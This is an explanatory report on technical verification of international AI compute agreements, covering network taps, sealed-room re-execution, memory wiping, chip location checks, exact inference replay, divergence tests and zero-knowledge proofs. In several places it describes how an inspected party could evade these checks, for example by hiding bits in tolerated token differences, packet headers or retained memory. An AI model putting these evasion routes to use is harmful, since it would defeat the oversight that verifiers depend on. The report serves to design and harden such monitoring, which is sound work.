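### A design that needs no jointly trusted chip

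Cankaya's working paper proposes a system of network taps and re-execution for two hostile states, each with the best hackers in the world. Builders should be able to add it to existing data centres within weeks or months, using parts already on sale. It should cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

The system separates recording from judging. Inspectors first enclose a group of chips, perhaps a few hundred for inference, so that all its communication with the outside passes through tapped cables. The tap hashes each customer's request as it goes in and the answer as it comes out. It contains only fixed circuits that hash whatever passes, so it can't distinguish a chatbot conversation from an engineer's login, and a hacker has little to attack.

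The verifier receives only the hashes. The tap might be hostile equipment, so the prover needs to know that it isn't also sending out secrets. An optical splitter, which is little more than two glass fibres fused together, gives the prover a copy of everything the tap transmits, and the prover recalculates the hashes to check that they match. A second device, controlled by the prover, receives the light signal and sends out a clean one, which removes any message hidden in the original's timing or colour. The verifier also gets a copy of the original signal to confirm that the prover hasn't altered the hashes. Both sides have to trust the glass, which they can inspect under a microscope, but neither has to trust the other's electronics.

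The prover stores the original data, along with a list of what each stretch of hashes represents. Weeks or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover takes the matching data to a sealed room in its own data centre, perhaps no larger than three server racks. The room contains at least three small clusters, including one the prover trusts, one the verifier trusts, and one supplied by a third party. Each cluster confirms that the data match the hashes, re-runs the declared work, and checks whether it follows the rules. Nothing leaves the room unless the clusters' results agree, and the output may then be only a list of hashes that passed or failed.

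A state may have no AI chip that it fully trusts, even for its own cluster. Cankaya proposes pairing a fast, untrusted chip with a small, simple computer that the state built itself. The simple computer gives the fast chip the inputs but withholds the result that the prover declared, so a sabotaged chip can't fake agreement with it.

Cankaya assumes that a cheating state wants to remain undetected, which makes occasional checks much more powerful. Cheating doesn't pay if

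p × C > G

where p is the chance of detection, C is the cost of getting caught and G is the gain from cheating. If exposure would cost ten times as much as the violation is worth, any chance of detection above 10 percent is enough. A state that cheated every day at that level of risk would have a 96 percent chance of exposure within a month.

Sampling can still miss a small share of false records. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 0.1 percent of the records are false, however large the site is. At a site with 200,000 chips, 0.1 percent of the work equals the output of 200 chips. That is negligible under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, but enough to reach a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP within months.

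The paper is a draft, with questions for engineers and diplomats throughout. One of the hardest is how to respond to a mismatch, which might come from cheating or from a stray particle flipping a bit in memory. A verifier that treats every fault as a violation will destroy the agreement with false accusations, but one that accepts every excuse will deter nobody. The parties would need extensive testing to learn what ordinary faults look like, and an agreed procedure for investigating any other mismatch.

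The design also shifts much of the burden of trust from the chips to the security of the buildings. Guards, cameras and sensors must stop anyone from bypassing the taps, including by radio or through the power lines. The sealed room needs even stricter protection, because the verifier's computers handle the prover's secrets there, and a leak of even a few bits could matter.

Training is harder to cover than inference. The chips in a training run exchange enormous amounts of data, so inspectors would have to enclose the whole cluster or tap its much faster internal links. In a separate research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's price. Taps on the internal links would probably have to be installed in phases.

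### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

The most detailed published design for a tap of this kind is in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). It describes a gateway that would sit at the edge of a data centre with 100,000 or more AI chips and hash all the site's traffic.

Hashing alone isn't enough, because a prover could hide messages in parts of the traffic that nobody can later check. For instance, every packet of internet data has a header with some fields that a computer can fill in as it likes. The gateway overwrites these fields and sends packets on a fixed schedule. Some of the replacement values have to be random for security reasons, and whoever chose them could use them to send messages. So the prover and the verifier each commit to a number, then both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines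 them so that neither side can control the result.

The gateway is meant to stop the results of a hidden job from leaving the data centre. It can't see what happens inside or stop anyone from running the job, and it doesn't limit secret messages going in. The researchers also exclude from their scope hidden data centres, physical security, the re-execution itself and any judgement about whether declared work is allowed.

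Proponents of these checks estimate that a large leak would remain. Re-running a model's answers may not reproduce them exactly, and a check that tolerates small differences lets the party being inspected hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the leak could reach 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the site runs at full capacity and that the inspected party controls every answer. Exact re-execution would close this leak, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) demonstrates that software can predict and reproduce the rounding that causes the differences. The next largest leaks are far smaller. Faked hardware failures, for example, could carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

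Nobody has built the gateway. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues don't think speed is the main obstacle, because other engineers have already built devices that clean up packet headers at full line speed. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

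A related design, in *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, measures the leak directly. The better a permitted computation predicts each token that leaves the site, the less room remains for results from undeclared work. It offers a choice of where to re-run the samples: the prover can do so inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier inside one that the prover controls. (A third option, zero-knowledge proofs, needs no enclosure.)

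### What exists in December 2026

Two companies are building test systems. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the firm's own pilot, which combines network taps with re-execution on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It also describes how Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment. It controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures, so they should be more informative than a developer's own tests.

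Amodo's published measurements are of a supporting technique, memory wiping. A hidden job needs somewhere to keep its model and data, so a verifier may want proof that a machine's memory is empty before a declared job starts. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a method in which the prover fills the whole memory with numbers calculated from a seed that the verifier supplies. The verifier then asks for numbers from random locations and allows a millisecond for each reply.

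A cheating prover might keep some hidden data, discard the numbers that belonged in that space, and recalculate them on request. The scheme prevents this by making each number depend on many others. In Amodo's setup, recalculating a missing number takes at least 65,536 hashes, and the processor can do only about 40,900 in a millisecond. This protection requires the prover to calculate far more numbers than it stores. Filling 130 gibibytes in the simplest way would take 61 hours, but dividing the memory into chunks and filling them in parallel is much faster. From tests on its own hardware, Amodo estimates that filling the memory of one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes.

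Those figures replace earlier ones that left out part of the security requirement. They exclude disks, which are the bottleneck. Amodo's one-terabyte drive slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed after the first 12 gibibytes and took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill. Filling the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system could take more than a day.

Much of the other engineering has barely started. The documentation for *Fides*, an open-source test version of a network tap, relates that Amodo graded the 17 strands of work that taps and re-execution require: four were active, six had not started and seven were not on track. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, about a proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready, which is more optimistic than *Verification for International AI Governance*.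 (The blog's author has recommended grants to organisations working on it.)

Checks on a chip's location are closer to becoming law, although their purpose is to enforce American export controls. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to track advanced AI chips to prevent smuggling to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: inspections, statements by companies, and signals from the chip itself. The last could build on attestation. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away.

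The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In November the bill was one of three chip measures under consideration for the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the defence package. Congress had not yet passed it.

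A location check would help find hidden data centres, but it doesn't reveal what a chip is doing. The arrangement is also one-sided, and China would have little reason to accept a treaty under which its chips sent their location to an American company.

### What each option would change

On-chip attestation requires the deepest redesign. Chipmakers would have to adopt thoroughly vetted, open designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper-proofing. New AI chips take years to arrive. Developers would also have to run system software that the verifier recognised. Changing one line of that software would change its measurement, so frequent small changes would be a nuisance, and a small, stable set of programs would be easier to attest.

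FlexHEGs could leave the AI chip unchanged, but they need new hardware around it. Manufacturers would have to build the secure processor and its enclosure, and fit them into servers tightly packed with chips, cables and cooling.

Network taps would change how the data centre is laid out and run. The operator would have to divide its chips into groups with few connections to the outside, and accept guards and sensors around them. It would have to account for all outgoing traffic, including remote logins and routine diagnostics, so it would have a reason to get rid of traffic it couldn't explain. It would also have to store its traffic, or rewrite its networking software so that repeating a computation produces identical packets.

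To make exact re-execution possible, the operator would record the type of chip, the precise weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only this last number changes from moment to moment. The operator would also have to avoid calculations whose results depend on which processor finishes first. Cankaya presents this as a way to get exact replays without burdensome limits on training or inference, and it does not change the model's architecture.

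Memory wiping might change how servers are built. Disks take much longer to wipe than other memory, so Amodo plans to study data centres that keep storage apart from the trays that hold the chips.

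## Proving which model produced an output

Network taps can give a verifier a trustworthy record of the text that left a data centre, but the record doesn't show which model produced it. A developer could attribute the output of a large, prohibited model to a small, permitted one. The verifier could detect this if it could match each output to a particular set of weights.

### The claim to check

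The verifier wants to establish that

y = F(w, x, r)

Here x is the input, w is the set of weights the prover has committed to, and y is the output. F is the exact procedure for running the model, including its architecture, number format and rule for choosing tokens. The claim also includes a random seed, r, because chatbots usually pick each token partly at random. A prover who could choose the seed could try many and keep the output they liked best. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore states the claim for a seed that the server did not choose.

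The verifier can run the same computation again, or it can demand a mathematical proof. (Attestation offers a third route, but it depends on trusting the chip's maker.)

### Why the same prompt can give different numbers

A server usually processes many requests together in a batch, so it can load each weight once and use it for all of them. The batch size changes as requests arrive and finish. The software picks a calculation routine to suit the batch size, and different routines add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

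Usually only the last digits differ. But if two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token then builds on different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the highest-scoring token, and gave 80 different answers.

Batch-invariant software prevents this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With the same type of chip and the same software, a verifier could then re-run one request by itself and get identical numbers. But an order that is fast for one batch size may be slow for another. The American company Thinking Machines Lab lost about 20 percent of its throughput this way, according to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. In April 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported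 minimal slowdown from the batch-invariant software for its V4 models, so the slowdown seems to depend a good deal on the engineering.

### Exact replay from a few recorded facts

The same June 2026 paper shows that a verifier can get exact matches on Nvidia chips without batch-invariant software. The verifier needs the prover's records of the hardware, model and software settings listed in the last section, including the batch size at each step, which is one whole number.

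In the experiments, repeated runs with these conditions fixed gave identical results, even on different cards of the same type. The number of other requests in the batch could affect a result, but their content never did.

The exception is atomic addition, an operation whose result depends on which processor finishes first. In the experiments, all the truly random variation came from atomic additions in a few routines for models with heavily compressed weights. One compressed version of the Qwen3 8B model gave varying results with one routine and identical results with another, so an operator can sometimes remove the variation by changing a setting.

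The verifier doesn't need the same chips. The paper describes a program that runs on ordinary processors (CPUs) and imitates every rounding step of an Nvidia chip. In one test, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers from an attention block, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. It also reproduced a complete pass through a model with 4 billion weights, though only for texts of up to 250 tokens. The program doesn't yet cover training, some of Nvidia's proprietary routines for short texts, or mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network and include most frontier models.

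Imitating a chip in software is slow, but the verifier only has to check a sample. The paper's smaller estimate assumes 3,200 requests a day, averaging 6,000 tokens each, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. By the rule of thumb for inference, re-running them takes

2 × 100 billion × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

About three modern server CPUs could do that much ordinary arithmetic in a day, and the sample would give about the same assurance as the 3,000 checks in Cankaya's design. For 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each, the estimate is about 275 CPUs.

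Imitating the chip's rounding would multiply both figures by at least ten, to about 30 and 2,750 CPUs. The paper's headline estimate of "tens to hundreds of CPUs" therefore holds for typical requests, but a large sample of very long ones could take thousands. Either would cost little compared with a frontier data centre.

Whoever re-runs the model needs its weights, so the re-run has to happen somewhere both sides trust, such as the sealed room in Cankaya's design. Jin and colleagues' block-by-block audit in a secure enclave is another option, because it covers inference as well as fine-tuning.

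### Accepting small differences

DiFR ("divergence from reference") is for cases where an exact replay isn't practical, for instance because the verifier has different chips or software. It compares the tokens the provider reported with those a trusted copy of the model would choose with the same seed.

At each step, a language model gives every possible token a score. Common inference software adds some random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The seed determines the noise, so the verifier can add exactly the same noise to its own scores. If its top choice differs from the provider's token, it calculates

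gap = total for the verifier's top choice − total for the provider's token

Suppose the verifier's totals are 12.40 for "cat" and 12.39 for "dog", and the provider reported "dog". Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.01, but probably not a gap of 3. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs. It can process the prompt and the finished reply in a single pass, which is often three to five times as fast as generating the reply.

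Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. When a provider secretly stored the weights with only 4 bits each, 300 tokens were enough to detect the change almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

The method was less sensitive when honest providers used different equipment. For the 30-billion-weight model, the standard version couldn't reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness setting when the honest runs came from two types of chip. A different way of combining the gaps restored most of the sensitivity. One popular software package gave results so different from the others that the researchers left it out of their main definition of honest behaviour for that model. Two rival states would have to negotiate such choices, and a broader definition would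 make cheating harder to detect.

A second version compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal numbers and can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. But these fingerprints show only that the declared model processed the text, not that it wrote it. They would be more useful to a customer worried about being given a cheaper model than to a treaty verifier who needs to know where the text came from.

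DiFR can detect a different model or a consistent change in settings, but its tolerance still allows a small leak of information in each token, which worries designers of network taps.

### How a network becomes a set of equations

With a cryptographic proof, the verifier needs neither the weights nor a powerful computer. The prover does much more computation than running the model required, and produces a file that the verifier can check on its own machine.

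The prover first rewrites the model's calculations as equations between whole numbers. If one step multiplies the inputs 2 and 5 by the weights 3 and 4 and adds the results, the equation is 3 × 2 + 4 × 5 = 26. Most of a language model's computation consists of sums like this, each with thousands of products. The prover lists the numbers in the calculation and commits to them. For a model with 32 billion weights and a text of 4,096 tokens, the list in Solberg's system has about 117 billion entries.

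The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, where numbers wrap around at a large prime (about 2.1 billion in Solberg's system), as hours do on a clock. Wrapping could make a false equation look true, so the proof must also show that no sum grew large enough to wrap.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes sumcheck, the usual shortcut for language models, which avoids checking billions of equations one by one. It checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds of questions, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

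Suppose the prover has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. Label their positions with two binary digits, a and b. This formula gives the right number at each position:

g(a, b) = (3 − a)(1 − b) + (5 + 2a)b

It also has a value when a and b are not 0 or 1, which is what makes the check possible.

1. The prover adds g(a, 0) and g(a, 1) and sends the result, 8 + a. The verifier checks that this is 8 when a is 0 and 9 when a is 1, making 17. It then picks a random value for a, say 4, which gives 12.
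2. The prover sends the formula for g(4, b), which is 14b − 1. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are −1 and 13, add up to 12. It then picks a random value for b, say 3, which gives 41.
3. The prover opens its commitment to show that g(4, 3) really is 41. The type of commitment used here lets it prove this one value without handing over the list.

A prover that claimed the total was 18 would have to send a false formula in the first round. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula and the true one would almost certainly give different values at a random value of a. The prover would then have another false claim to defend in the next round, and in the end it would have to contradict its own commitment. Solberg's system picks these random values from about 10³⁷ possibilities, so a false total is extremely unlikely to pass.

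The prover can create the proof without interacting with the verifier by calculating each random value from a hash of its messages so far. The result is a file that anyone can check later. If the prover also masks its messages and commitments with random numbers, the proof can be zero-knowledge and reveal nothing about the weights.

### Why decimals and softmax are expensive

This method works well for adding and multiplying whole numbers, but AI chips mostly use floating-point numbers, which consist of digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. For each operation, the chip may have to line up the points, round the result and adjust the exponent, and the proof needs extra equations for these steps.

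Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, compared integer and floating-point proofs of the main matrix multiplications in one of the 48 blocks of a 14-billion-weight model. The integer proof took 95 seconds for a single token. By scaling up smaller measurements, they estimated that the floating-point proof would take about 34 hours, nearly 1,300 times as long. Practical systems therefore prove an integer version of the model.

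Softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive proportions that add up to 1, is difficult for another reason. It uses exponentials and division, which a proof system can't efficiently express as additions and multiplications. The prover instead proves that every input-output pair in the calculation appears in a public table of permitted pairs. Attention applies softmax to scores for pairs of tokens, so the number of lookups grows roughly with the square of the text's length. In the *zkLLMPoT* benchmarks (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), softmax took 56 to 64 percent of the proving time for models with just over a billion weights.

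The prover also handles far more data than the model does. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of light fine-tuning on a 7-billion-weight model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The job fits on one chip only because the software processes one layer at a time.

### Proving time from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, zkLLM proved one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds, after 986 seconds of one-time preparation for that model. Critics estimated that proving a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days, but they assumed a separate proof for each new token. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, prove a whole reply at once. By Xia and colleagues' account, their system proves up to 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. In 2025, *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, took about 22 seconds to prove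 a single pass of GPT-2.

In November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, which proves inference for Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. Solberg's Sable followed the same month. The table compares the largest published zkLLM test with three recent systems. Each of the four ran on a single GPU, but the GPUs differed.

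| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds | Under 200 kilobytes |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53 tokens a second | 4.4 to 7.9 megabytes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens in 223 seconds | About 19 megabytes per request |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 135 megabytes |

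The proofs differ in what they establish. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely continuation of a text. It can also check every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. Sable checks the whole reply, including the random choices and the rule for when to stop, but unlike FlashProve, it does not hide the weights.

Sable's published figures allow a direct comparison with ordinary running time. The software that serves Sable's integer model took 1.86 seconds to read a long prompt and write 16 tokens, 4,096 tokens in all. Proving the same work on the same GPU took 92.5 seconds:

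92.5 ÷ 1.86 ≈ 50

The ratio is about 90 when the comparison is with a faster commercial-style server running the same model in 8-bit floating point. At $2.50 an hour for the GPU, the proof costs 6.4 cents. Checking it takes 19 seconds on one CPU core.

A company that proved every reply would therefore need about 50 more GPUs for each one serving customers. If it proved one reply in a thousand, chosen at random by the verifier, it would need about 5 percent more computing. It could also prove the 3,200 requests a day from the CPU estimate. At Sable's speed, a 6,000-token request takes about 136 seconds to prove, so about five GPUs could prove them all in a day for a model of this size.

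Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to that plan than speed. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of Sable's proofs would reveal the model's weights, and at 3,200 proofs a day the prover would reach that number within a week. Solberg recommends the current version of Sable for open-weight models, whose weights are already public. A rival state would need a zero-knowledge system such as FlashProve. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to read the same text.

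Checking only part of the calculation takes much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that, with this approach, committing to the record of a run takes 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-weight model, while zkLLM needs 388 seconds to prove the same model. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes.

Song also samples, but checks the floating-point calculations that the server actually ran, allowing for rounding. At the default settings, the guarantee applies only if at least half of the computation or half of the tokens break the rules. Lowering the threshold to a tenth would take about 6.6 times as much proving work. A treaty verifier would probably want the lower threshold, because a state could do a lot of prohibited work with 40 percent of a large data centre.

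### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

In principle, a prover could use the same methods to show that a declared training run produced a model, without anyone repeating the run. The proof would have to cover the prediction, the correction and the weight update at every step, and the computation needed to produce it adds up over the whole run.

Liang and colleagues compare several proof systems. Kaizen, a 2024 system, took 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million weights. ZKAudit took 328 seconds per step for a model about a third that size. Checking a Kaizen proof took only 0.13 seconds, and the proof file was 1.6 megabytes.

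For language models, proofs have so far covered a narrower task. VeriLoRA proves fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, Xia and colleagues report that proving each training step takes 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to the declared run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which took 10,000 chips 26 days, the proof would occupy those chips for about 71 years. Re-running 300 segments of that run would add only 3 percent to the original computation.

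Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by having the developer prove the finished model's score on a test instead. The developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The researchers estimate that the proof for a 512-token test would take 41 to 59 seconds on models with just over a billion weights, and 131 seconds at 13 billion. They added up benchmarks of separate operations to get these times, and the benchmarks cover most but not all of the proof.

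Proving a model's test score would help enforce a rule that developers must test models before release. The verifier could confirm, without seeing the weights, that the test ran on the committed model and that the developer reported the score correctly. The proof would not help enforce a cap on training compute, because a good score doesn't show how many operations were used to train the model.

### What a verified output leaves open

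Neither re-execution nor a proof shows that a model is safe. If a model gives dangerous advice, both methods will confirm that the advice came from that model. Even a proven score on a safety test covers only the questions in the test, and Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificates as a general guarantee of safety.

Neither method rules out that the developer also ran other computations. Song points out that such a proof shows that the provider has a valid record of the computation, but not which GPU performed it. A developer could answer customers with the declared model on some chips and train a prohibited model on others, and every proof about the customers' answers would still be valid.

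To rule that out, a verifier would still need network taps and compute accounting. It would also need a training transcript or other evidence that the declared model was allowed.

### What each method asks of the model

Exact replay places few constraints on the model's design, partly because modern inference software rarely uses atomic additions. Atomic additions are more common in training, but repeatable alternatives exist, and DeepSeek already uses them. Some mixture-of-experts systems may be harder to replay. If each expert can handle only a limited number of tokens, one customer's request can affect which experts process another's, so the verifier would have to replay the whole batch.

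Batch-invariant software makes replay simpler, but it also removes the trace that batch size leaves in the output. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* suggests that a treaty could instead require software whose results depend on batch size, to help detect operators that hide extra work by leaving requests out of their declared batches. However, the trace is faint, and hardware differences obscured it when the experiments replayed work on a different type of chip without imitating the original chip's rounding.

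Cryptographic proofs require much more of the developer, which has to serve an integer version of its model with a fixed rule for every rounding step, because the proof applies only to that version. In Sable, the integer version of Qwen2.5 agreed with the original on the most likely token 86 percent of the time. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3 percent higher. Integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. For large batches, the integer version generated text at 79 percent of the speed of an 8-bit floating-point version.

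In tests on three sizes of GPT-2, Yoon and colleagues found that proofs took about as long with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. Proving time rises sharply only when sums no longer fit in the proof's finite field. A developer would therefore do better to choose the most precise format whose sums fit than to compress the model as far as possible.

The lookup tables can also damage a model's predictions if its internal numbers vary too widely. At one point in a 7-billion-weight model, the inputs ranged from 0 to about 65,000, and a table with 65,536 entries treated two-thirds of them as zero, which made the model's predictions useless. A table 256 times as large restored them, but using tables that large for other functions made the proof for a small model 2.6 times slower. Proofs would be faster for a model whose numbers stay within a narrow range.

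Solberg's results also suggest which architectures would be faster to prove. A mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights took 85 seconds to prove for 4,096 tokens, compared with 122 seconds for a conventional model of similar size, because the proof covers only the experts that each token uses. That saving is modest given that the model uses only about a tenth of its weights at a time. Proving time also grew faster than text length, with one text of 16,384 tokens taking 57 percent longer than four texts of 4,096. In some current models, most layers use only recent tokens, and Solberg expects that design to remove most of the extra work.

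## Which training and serving methods verification would reward

A developer can make its systems easier to verify by changing its pipeline, meaning the software, hardware and records it uses to train and serve models, while leaving the models themselves unchanged. A treaty would push developers toward such a change only if the savings on verification outweighed any loss of performance or flexibility, and only if inspectors couldn't verify the systems just as well without it.

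### Deterministic serving

Batch-invariant software makes re-execution cheaper, because the verifier doesn't have to recreate the whole batch to check one request.

The loss in speed depends heavily on the engineering. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, January 2026) tested the deterministic mode of SGLang, a popular program for serving language models. With eleven simultaneous requests, SGLang normally produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the eleven needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use slower routines, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second.

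Much of the loss came from matrix multiplication. On one such task, the standard routine performed up to 527 trillion operations a second and the batch-invariant one only 194 trillion. For small batches, the standard routine saves time by splitting each long sum among several groups of processors, but how it splits them depends on the batch size. The batch-invariant routine didn't split sums this way. It also didn't use some features of newer chips, which better engineering could fix. Gond and colleagues suggested that the slowdown and the engineering effort might explain why operators at the time used deterministic inference mostly for debugging and verification.

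Two papers from November 2026 describe methods that recover most of the speed. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, noticed that many fast routines are already batch-invariant, so the server only has to stop switching between them as the batch changes. Their software finds the few values that control the switching and fixes them before serving starts. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of the batch instead. The table compares both methods with the deterministic modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM.

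| Method | Models tested | Time compared with ordinary serving |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 30 and 70 billion weights | 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token |
| vLLM's deterministic mode | 30 and 70 billion weights | 2.8 to 10.3 times as long per token |
| Fixing the choice of routine | 30 and 70 billion weights | 1 to 22 percent longer per token |
| Fixing the shape of the batch | 8 and 14 billion weights, in batches of four | 5 to 7 percent longer |

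The most extreme figures come from overloaded servers, whose queues kept growing during the test. In two comparisons at loads the servers could handle, the built-in modes still took at least twice as long as Xin and colleagues' method.

That method somewhat reduces the operator's flexibility, because the best settings depend on the traffic. On the 30-billion-weight model, settings chosen for chat made requests about long documents take up to 4.2 times as long. On the 70-billion-weight model, the worst mismatch made requests take only 22 percent longer. Finding new settings takes 10 to 20 minutes per type of traffic, but the operator would have to tell the verifier which settings applied when.

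Gond and colleagues proposed making only selected requests deterministic. The server generates text at full speed, then replays the latest tokens in a fixed order and discards any that don't match. This suits a company that needs repeatable answers for a few tests, but a treaty verifier would choose its sample after the answers had been generated, so every answer would have to be repeatable. When Xin and colleagues made all requests deterministic this way, the typical request took four to five times as long as it did with their own method.

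### Why some developers want determinism anyway

DeepSeek built deterministic software without any treaty. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its latest family of models, describes the loss in performance as minimal. For the attention step, DeepSeek's engineers wrote one routine that handles each text within a single group of processors and a second that adds the numbers in exactly the same order, so the server can switch between them without changing the result. The report gives debugging as a benefit of deterministic training. If two runs should match exactly and don't, engineers know something is broken.

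Reinforcement learning gives developers another reason to make serving and training calculations match. As the model generates practice attempts, the server records each token's probability. The training program then recalculates these probabilities, and the method works best if the two sets agree. With ordinary software and an 8-billion-weight model, Xin and colleagues found that the probabilities matched exactly for between 1 and 48 percent of tokens. Using identical routines for serving and training raised this to 100 percent and increased the time per token by at most 4 percent.

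The mismatch can ruin a training run. In a test with a 1.5-billion-weight model, the average reward under ordinary software fell from 0.733 to 0.436 within about 200 steps, and the model's score on a mathematics competition dropped from 29.2 to 8.5 percent. With identical routines, training remained stable and the reward reached 0.843, though each token took 18 percent longer. Xin and colleagues deliberately chose a recipe that had failed for other researchers, who had reduced the mismatch by switching to a different number format. Determinism is therefore one remedy among several, but a developer that does a lot of reinforcement learning could reasonably accept the slowdown even without inspections.

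### Declared code and complete logs

If a developer freezes its code and declares it, the verifier has fewer programs to review for attestation and fewer versions to keep for re-execution. The verifier needs the old versions because updates can change the results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that major updates to the mathematical software changed a model's internal numbers by 1 to 5 percent, while minor differences in the chips' built-in software changed nothing.

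The developer mostly loses the freedom to make quick changes. Software by Xin and colleagues suggests what strict declaration would be like. If a request falls outside the conditions its fixed settings cover, the server stops with an error instead of choosing another routine. An inspector would welcome that, but a company with paying customers might not. DeepSeek's programming tool is less strict. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification*, the tool follows the standard rounding rules unless an engineer deliberately chooses a faster approximation.

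Complete logs make re-execution possible and help the verifier account for each chip's time. For inference, most of the storage goes to the text. Suppose a site has 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, and the log uses four bytes per token. The log would grow by about 140 terabytes a day, or 12 petabytes in three months. Recording the batch size at every step would add about 1 percent if each batch held 100 requests.

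Logging training adds more overhead. The block-by-block audit of fine-tuning, for instance, added 11 to 36 percent to training time. Developers save checkpoints anyway, but they have less reason of their own to keep every abandoned experiment.

### Separate clusters and slow connections

Keeping training and inference on separate clusters would make each easier to recognise from its electrical signals. It would also prevent the operator from using idle inference chips for training. For example, if customers need a whole inference cluster for 16 hours a day but only half of it for eight hours each night, the operator wastes a sixth of the cluster's capacity unless it finds another use for the spare chips.

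Reinforcement learning can run on separate clusters. In the 1.5-billion-weight test, Xin and colleagues generated attempts on one chip and trained on another. But the trainer has to keep sending new weights to the chips that generate attempts. A model with 100 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes and takes 16 seconds to send over a link of 100 gigabits a second.

A verifier could also restrict the link. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast internal connections but only a slow connection to the outside. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, the whole group needs to send out only about 8 megabits a second. To join a larger training run, the group would have to exchange its calculated corrections with other groups. For the 100-billion-weight model, these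 corrections also amount to about 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days to send once at that speed. The chips in an ordinary training run exchange results about once a second.

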